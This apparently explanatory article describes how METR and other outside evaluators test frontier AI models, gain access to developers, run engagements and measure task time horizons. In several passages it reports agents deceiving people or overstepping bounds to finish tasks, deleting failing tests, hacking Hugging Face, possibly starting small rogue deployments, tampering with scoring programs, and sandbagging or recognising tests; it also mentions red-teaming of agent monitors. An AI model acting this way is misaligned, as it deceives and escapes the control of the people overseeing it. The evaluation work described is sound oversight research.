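# Third-party evaluation of frontier AI: how METR and similar organisations test models, check developers' claims and track AI-driven acceleration

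## What are third-party evaluators of frontier AI, and what do they look for?

Third-party evaluators of frontier AI are organisations that examine the most capable AI models and the companies that build them, from outside those companies. Most are small nonprofits, though commercial firms have begun to join them. They test models, often before release, and read the developers' arguments about risk. In 2026 some also began to work inside the companies for days or weeks at a time. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") has published the most about its methods.

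A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its claims. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do, just as a driving test shows whether someone can keep to the speed limit but not whether they will when driving alone.

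That gap matters because of *misalignment*, which is when a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. For example, an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer over many steps with little supervision) asked to repair a program until it passes all its tests might delete the tests that fail. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish the task or appear to finish it. It knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, of an agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

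*Takeoff* is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply, chiefly because AI does more of the work of improving AI. *AI R&D acceleration* is how much faster AI research and development moves with AI than it would without it, so a factor of two means a year's progress in six months. It is easy to overestimate. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view from which some colleagues dissent, makes this point about Anthropic's figure. Even so, under standard economic assumptions, and if the new code is as good as the old, Kwa found in every model tried that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output.

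### Why a developer's word is not enough

A developer knows far more about its models than anyone else because it has the unreleased versions, the logs of its agents' recent activity, the training records, and the staff who can explain them. It cannot publish all of this information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The public therefore sees only what the company selects, and the company benefits when that selection suggests low risk, since a finding of high risk may delay a product's release and require expensive safeguards.

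A developer can distort the picture without lying. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared that line with the private version of the report, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both wordings fit the estimate, but without an outside reader the public would not have known how close it was to two.

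The harm could also fall on people who have no say in the company's decisions. An earlier version of METR's home page argued that if an AI system poses a significant risk of global catastrophe, the decision to develop or release it "can't lie only with the company that creates it". The point came up again in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI limited what outside investigators could examine. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if a plane's manufacturer restricted a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026).

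Air-crash investigators have decades of agreed method behind them, which evaluators of frontier AI do not. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, called the science of loss-of-control risk nascent and worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and no one has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Evaluators often have to work out what a good test would be while carrying it out, whereas financial auditors can check accounts against existing rules.

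### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In early 2023 the team tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. ARC published a note about this work on 17 March, according to METR's *Research* page.

The tests were informal pilots or research collaborations. Some people took them for audits, but METR later rejected that description. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the results would affect a decision to release. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 documentation that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) and did not have the final version, which was better at some of the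 relevant skills. A reassuring result from a weaker model, without the extra training that might have brought out its abilities, could support only a modest conclusion about the released model.

At the time, ARC Evals mostly wanted to know whether a model could keep itself running without human help. It described its aim as early warning of models with dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) set out a way to test whether an agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles, abilities it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model with these abilities might be hard to shut down, regardless of why it spread.

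According to METR's *Updates* page, ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave its parent organisation, and on 4 December it became an independent nonprofit called METR. Its stated purpose has since widened. METR now says it studies the most advanced AI agents to find out "whether their developers are on track to lose control of them", which covers the developer as well as the model. An agent with alarming abilities is less of a threat if its developer would notice it misbehaving and could stop it, so METR now also studies whether agents might do things that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them if they did.

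Earlier versions of the same page listed finding new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI systems would probably be able to do at some point. According to a footnote, METR removed the example because AI systems can now do it.

### Who examines what

Several other organisations do related work, each with its own centre of gravity.

| Organisation | Kind of body | What it mainly examines |
|---|---|---|
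| METR | Nonprofit | Whether developers could lose control of AI agents; how far AI speeds up AI research |
| Apollo Research | Specialist research company | Deceptive behaviour by models, and the systems meant to catch it |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit | Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and long-run trends in AI |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biology, above all whether a model could help someone cause an outbreak |
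| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Whether safeguards would hold against a model that tried to get round them |
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Commercial consultancy | Models, their alignment and their safeguards, under contract to a developer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Security risks from advanced AI, on behalf of the British state |

The divisions between evaluators are loose. Epoch AI and METR jointly built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. METR reported that current agents can complete such tasks even when they would take a person weeks. Apollo Research, after some years of testing models before release, has also begun to attack the monitors that watch over coding agents. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) covers its first target, the feature of Anthropic's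 software that decides whether to allow or block an agent's next action. METR has done the same kind of work at Anthropic and OpenAI, the second time with someone from Redwood Research.

Accenture is the newest and by far the largest of these firms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's, and that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic pays for the service, though Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic considers this arrangement worse than pooled or government funding.

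Developers also have their own test teams, which usually see more than any outsider. An internal team can follow a model through training, rerun experiments quickly and ask the engineers about odd results. But it works for the company whose product it is judging, and management decides which findings to release. A third party has a separate employer and a reputation that does not depend on the product's success, though it usually knows less about the model. How much less depends on the access the developer grants, and the gap has narrowed. In October 2026, Anthropic said that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access.

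A state institute is also outside the developer, but it answers to a government. It can draw on what the security services know, and its government can pass laws if companies refuse to cooperate. It must also weigh that government's interests, such as attracting AI companies or keeping some findings secret. METR lists the UK institute as both a partner and a donor, so the two are not wholly separate.

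### Five kinds of work

Capability tests are the oldest and most familiar kind of evaluation. The evaluator gives a model tasks and checks which ones it can complete. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 this way before OpenAI and Anthropic released them in 2026.

An acceleration estimate is a figure for how much AI speeds up a developer's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from the published text. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. A company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people, so evaluators still have to work out how much of the change comes from AI.

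In a review of a risk report, the evaluator judges whether the evidence supports a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are. METR (2026), for example, wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence about the overall level of risk. An evaluator may also accept the conclusion but dispute part of the argument for it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such reviews vary a good deal in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal report for their *Review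 of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called the review relatively lightweight.

A company-wide assessment covers everything a developer is running, including models it uses only internally, and the monitoring of those systems. METR published its first in May 2026, after gaining access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

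Incident investigations try to establish what AI agents did, and why, after something has gone wrong. According to The Decoder, the questions METR proposed for such investigations include whether the agents deceived people, whether they colluded with one another, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face hack for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

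## What do developers let evaluators see, and how does an engagement run?

What an evaluator can find out depends on what the developer lets it see. Access ranges from using an account anyone can open to working inside the company.

| What the evaluator gets | Question it can then try to answer |
|---|---|
| The public model | What can anyone with an account get the model to do? |
| An early copy, before release | Should the developer delay the release or add safeguards? |
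| The raw chain of thought | Why did the model act as it did, and did it realise it was in a test? |
| A version without refusals | What could the model do for someone who got round its safeguards? |
| Internal documents and usage data | What does the developer know, and what have its models done on its own systems? |
| Interviews with staff | Do the written procedures work that way in practice? |
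| Employee-like access on site | What has the developer not thought to hand over, or not wanted to? |

An evaluator can have some of these without the others. Jurkovic and colleagues, for instance, worked from a single internal document.

Evaluators can test the public model without anyone's permission, and other researchers can repeat the test. But the results come too late to affect the release, and they don't cover models that the developer keeps for its own use.

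Evaluators who get a model before its release may still be unable to measure its limits. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR did not have enough harder tasks to find the limit. METR judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

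The *chain of thought* is the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. Developers often hide it from users or show them only a summary. The raw text can help an evaluator tell whether a model could not do a task or chose to fail, although a model may not write down everything that influences it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to the raw text from internal models in early 2026, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary.

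Refusals cause a different problem, because a model that declines to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and many also run classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. IT Brief New Zealand reported that some outside cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. The models kept their safety training, so even these tests may have understated the models' abilities. Removing safeguards also makes testing more dangerous. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found records suggesting that models might have reached the internet, and it now plans tighter controls on outside testers' environments.

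Internal documents, usage data and interviews let an evaluator study the company as well as the model. The evaluator can compare what the company has written down with what its agents did, and ask staff why the two differ. An evaluator with an employee's access can also search for information and follow leads promptly, whereas one who depends on requests has to know what to ask for. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, argues that working inside the company allows deeper and more flexible assessment of risks that depend on internal systems and practices. It can also be more secure than sending sensitive material to an outside office.

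### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic's announcement of 15 October 2026 is the most detailed public description of employee-like access. The month before, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Anthropic had signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, workspace, and access to internal tools and systems. Their access is roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on misalignment risk.

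Anthropic withholds from the team a short list of categories agreed in advance, including customer data, communications covered by lawyer-client privilege, and the architecture of its models, meaning their internal design. Anthropic says it withholds architecture because evaluators also work with competitors and might accidentally reveal something, and because a model's design is seldom relevant to how risky it is. When the design is relevant, Anthropic says it will share the information after explicit internal approval. Withholding architecture may matter more when METR studies the pace of research, since better architectures are one result of faster research.

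Only this small team, working under an enforceable contract, has this access. METR must keep the rest of its staff away from the team's work, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the first, for narrow studies, Anthropic chooses what the evaluator sees and must approve what the evaluator publishes. In the second, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require it to remove certain kinds of information, but the evaluator may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. In the third, the evaluator has similar publication rights and employee-like access, so it can watch training and safeguards at work. METR is in the third tier. Anthropic's other partners are at an earlier stage and have less information and narrower rights to publish.

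Anthropic therefore cannot veto METR's findings, though it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into a category it can remove. METR can tell readers what access it had. Anthropic's redaction rights may be broader in practice than in the announcement. In its November assessment of research at Anthropic, METR wrote that the company had the right to redact any non-public information, and did not mention categories.

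Anthropic says the arrangement is meant to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. It compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do. The comparison holds for access, but a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic describes its arrangement as voluntary. Anthropic also says every frontier developer should adopt a similar one.

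It also set out four things that an evaluator needs:

- expertise, including an understanding of how tests go wrong, for example when a model behaves well only because it thinks it is in a test;
- independence, which means holding no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or operations;
- enough access to assess the risks properly;
- freedom to publish what it observes and concludes.

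SecureBio, another organisation in the announcement, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it wider access after that review. For an earlier pilot review, which SecureBio published in July, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months.

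Anthropic pays Accenture for work that includes attacking the safeguards to find weak points and helping both companies build expertise. The payment is in tension with Anthropic's own criterion of independence. Anthropic and several nonprofits, including METR, are discussing pilots in which the evaluators would fund some of the embedded work themselves. Hugging Face has no defined role yet. Anthropic says only that it is in early discussions with Hugging Face and several other organisations.

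EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic also aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

On the day of the announcement, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, told a conference that reviewers also need expertise suited to the system they are reviewing, and that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods. To repeat a test, another team may need the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. It may also need the same *harness*, the software that lets the model use tools and carry out tasks, because a weak model in a good harness can outperform a stronger one in a poor harness.

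Employee-like access makes this difficulty worse. Hardly anyone can check what six people saw on Anthropic's internal systems, whereas anyone can rerun a test of a public model, so readers have to rely on the team's competence and on how fully it explains its methods. A second team with the same access could catch mistakes. Anthropic says it wants to eventually have several evaluators in the top tier, each publishing its own analysis.

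### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's plan. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI gives each assessor what its study needs, which may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

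METR's first study there will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can sample *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during training), read records of the model's attempts, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within that run, but the first phase doesn't cover other runs.

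Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims about the risk from OpenAI's models: that training did not reward them for working against their developers, that hard testing does not bring out such behaviour, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, will mostly report to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve safety, which is closer to consulting than to public scrutiny.

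METR reported that in 2026 outside staff stress-tested the internal monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic and then at OpenAI, and found new weaknesses both times.

### An engagement from start to finish

METR's exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 is a useful example because METR described the procedure as well as the results.

**Scope and terms.** The parties first agree on what the evaluator will examine and under what conditions. GovAI lists seven matters to settle for an embedded assessment: its scope, information-gathering methods, duration, timing, terms of engagement, what the evaluator may disclose, and whom it alerts if it finds something serious. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company in the 2026 exercise could withdraw partway through for any reason. A company that disliked the early results could have left before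 publication, so METR had to keep all four willing to continue.

In its early years, METR acknowledged that it had no formal arrangements or access commitments from developers, although some had given it non-public access and free computing credits. In October 2026 it published its approach to working with AI companies. Under that approach, METR had the right to tell readers of its November assessment whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

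**Security and confidentiality.** Before a developer shares an unreleased model, it needs to know that the evaluator will not leak the model. METR, which described its precautions in February 2026, assigns information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, which is closed even to most METR staff. Documents and chat channels carry the level as a prefix, so nobody has to remember it. METR's own methods and test tasks are open to more of its staff, and it eventually publishes much of this work.

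The most restricted information concerns unreleased models. Only the researchers on an evaluation know what the model can do, when METR is testing it and which company made it, and only they can see its output. Everyone refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as "playful-panda lab", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. METR also makes a private copy of its testing and analysis code for each evaluation, which only the people on that evaluation can open.

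Many of the rules deal with accidental disclosure. For example, a meeting's title may appear on the screen outside the room. Saying that METR does *not* have access to one company's new model helps listeners narrow down whose model it does have, and a bet on a public prediction market could reveal similar information. New staff therefore practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

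The precautions also limit what METR's experts can say. For example, they may comment on a particular gap in a company's published safety policy, but outside official statements they should not say that no company has a model close to doing some task, because listeners might reasonably assume the remark was based on inside knowledge. The rule deprives the public of some informed opinion, but without it developers would have good reason to share less.

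METR requires phishing-resistant logins and allows access to most services only from approved devices. It tests and audits its security at least once a year and gets ongoing feedback from outside experts. METR (2026) disclosed that in March someone stole a key to public models and ran up a substantial bill, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident leaked sensitive information, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. A small nonprofit that holds secrets from several rival companies is an attractive target, which is one argument for having evaluators work on the developer's own machines.

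**Testing and data requests.** In the 2026 exercise, METR tested the companies' internal models and reviewed non-public evidence about how well each company could control its agents. Other engagements involve more reading than testing. For its November review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR had the private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data.

**Questions to staff.** Evaluators question staff because documents raise questions that only the people who wrote them can answer. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR used existing internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

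An evaluator may not be able to publish what a developer's employees tell it. Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo Research can use information from conversations with employees only if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI provides a formal *attestation*, a statement of fact that the evaluator relies on without checking. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A candid remark from an engineer may therefore be most useful as a clue about what to investigate.

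METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, based on its tests and analysis. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose in a single public report, but they had no editorial control over the text.

METR sent each company a draft of the public report a week before the planned publication date. It presented this as notice, not as a request for approval, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information the companies had offered. Developers had more power under older terms. Anthropic could have suppressed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it removed nothing. In response to its feedback, the reviewers made small clarifications and improved the method of an experiment, without changing any of their conclusions.

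**Publication.** The final report should let readers see how much the evaluator had to leave out. In the 2026 exercise, METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admitted was subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were cut without any note. By November METR was more explicit, and its assessment of Anthropic's research included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to conceal.

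Months can pass between a discovery inside a company and a published report, and the company may train or deploy a more capable model in that time. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent findings.

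## How do evaluators measure what a model can do on its own?

Most tests of AI models produce a percentage, such as the share of programming problems a model solved. A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the problems, and it stops being informative once the best models solve nearly all of them. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled humans. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025 and put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of the time, at about 50 minutes.

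METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Much of the argument about the chart is about how METR produces each point on it.

### From tasks to a horizon

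METR first assembles a suite of tasks. The 2025 suite had 170, which take humans between one second and 16 hours, and a revision in January 2026 had 228. Typical tasks include writing a function or training a program to classify data. Nearly all involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private (METR, 2026), which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

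Contractors then make timed attempts at the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and that they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. Each task typically gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

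Next, METR connects the model to a harness and adjusts the setup on a small group of practice tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious successes.

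Agents nearly always succeed at the shortest tasks and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to this decline, using the logarithm of human time because the tasks range from seconds to many hours:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and b to the agent's successes and failures, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8, where log₂(h/t) = ln 4 / b, or about 1.39/b.

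A hypothetical model might have a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. If t is its 80% horizon, log₂(16/t) is about 2.3, so t is about a fifth of 16 hours, or 3.2 hours. The same curve predicts success on about 92% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour tasks. The fivefold gap between the two horizons is realistic, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found roughly that ratio.

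The 80% horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different shape, in which an agent's chance of success halves with every fixed increase in task length. Under that assumption, the imaginary model's 80% horizon would be just over five hours instead of 3.2 hours. METR tried several reasonable alternatives on real data and found that they cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The results differ because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten METR's usual curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one.

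Many employers would want to know the 99% horizon, but METR does not report one. METR (2026) estimated that measuring it would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost all of them free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

### Why 16 hours is not two days of anyone's work

The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.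 Users therefore gain a lot from knowing which kind of task they have, and they cannot learn this from the horizon alone.

The human times come from METR's contractors, who start each task without any background, so a 16-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer 16 hours. Someone who has worked on the same software for years might need far less time. Handing the task to the agent would save that person only the shorter time, minus the time spent checking the result, which at a 50% success rate is wrong half the time.

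Other kinds of work can have very different horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, though they were growing at a similar rate. If that ratio still held, a model with a 16-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes on these tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

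Many jobs also involve other people and have no clear test of success. An employee may spend months on a project, but much of that time goes on agreeing what to do and working with colleagues. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because the work is easy to divide among many people. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) pointed out that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

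### The estimates so far

The first paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. Later measurements point to faster growth, so the seven-month figure is now mainly of historical interest.

| METR's estimate | Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes | not shown here |
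| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| March 2026, corrected | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | not shown here |

In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the trend changed. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of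 difficulty. The pace of progress had not changed between the two estimates, so a small difference in doubling time may not mean that progress has sped up or slowed down.

METR lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, published in February 2026, to about 12 hours on 3 March. METR lists no new test of the model between the two estimates. The change came from correcting a mistake in *regularization*, a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. Such a penalty usually flattens the curve. When the model succeeds at most of the available tasks, a flatter curve tends to reach 50% at a longer task length, so a mistake in the penalty would be consistent with an estimate that was too high. The correction was small compared with the uncertainty, since the new interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

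Two months later, METR added the March estimate for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The estimate of "at least 16 hours" therefore partly reflects the limits of those tasks. The lower end of the interval, 8.5 hours, is also below the central estimate for Opus 4.6, so these figures alone are not enough to conclude that Mythos Preview had the longer horizon.

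METR published its newest figures on 20 November 2026, using a suite with much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month doubling time.

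Even people close to the work have been surprised. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, she thought that forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Forty hours is about a working week, although the November figure comes from different tasks.

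The trend has held up better under outside checks than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. The horizons themselves changed much more. For example, METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised horizons by 28–47%, because people who gave up might have needed much longer than those who finished.

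A constant doubling time still may not mean constant progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI and found that difficulty hardly rose between two-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of this range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above it, so the chart probably makes the progress between them look larger than it was. Today's models are well past this range.

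### What distorts a score

*Elicitation* is the use of prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out a model's best performance in a test. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous than overestimating it when a developer wants to argue that the model could not do something harmful. METR tries to avoid this by choosing among several harnesses, including the developers' own coding tools, and by checking whether the model had enough budget to finish. A model may also recognise the test or deliberately do badly, and better prompts may not fix this.

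METR got some idea of how much the harness matters when it moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. When METR ran the old tasks in both, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, and GPT-4o had 9.2 minutes and 6. Both models solved significantly more in Vivaria. But on the revised tasks, o3 had almost the same horizon in each, at 116 and 119 minutes. The choice between these two harnesses mattered less than the choice of tasks, but the comparison does not show how well a model could perform if a team spent months trying to get the best results from it.

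Cheating, such as tampering with the program that scores a task, has the opposite effect. In June 2025, METR reported increasingly clear examples on its tasks, with some agents getting impossibly high scores. METR also found cheating in apparently successful runs on long tasks during its assessment of early 2026.

A modest amount of cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose an agent honestly solves 35% of 16-hour tasks and cheats on another 15%. If the evaluator counts both as successes, the agent's horizon is 16 hours. Counting the cheating as failure reduces the horizon to about eight hours, assuming the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example. Neither treatment measures the agent's ability exactly, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review to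 decide the scores. It has also changed or removed tasks that made cheating easy. The review takes time, and reviewers can miss a well-hidden shortcut.

A shortage of long tasks causes much of the uncertainty in the newest estimates. In March 2026 the suite had no task over 30 hours, and of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left the model's upper limit unclear. METR had the same trouble with Mythos 5. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the evaluator has to guess the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

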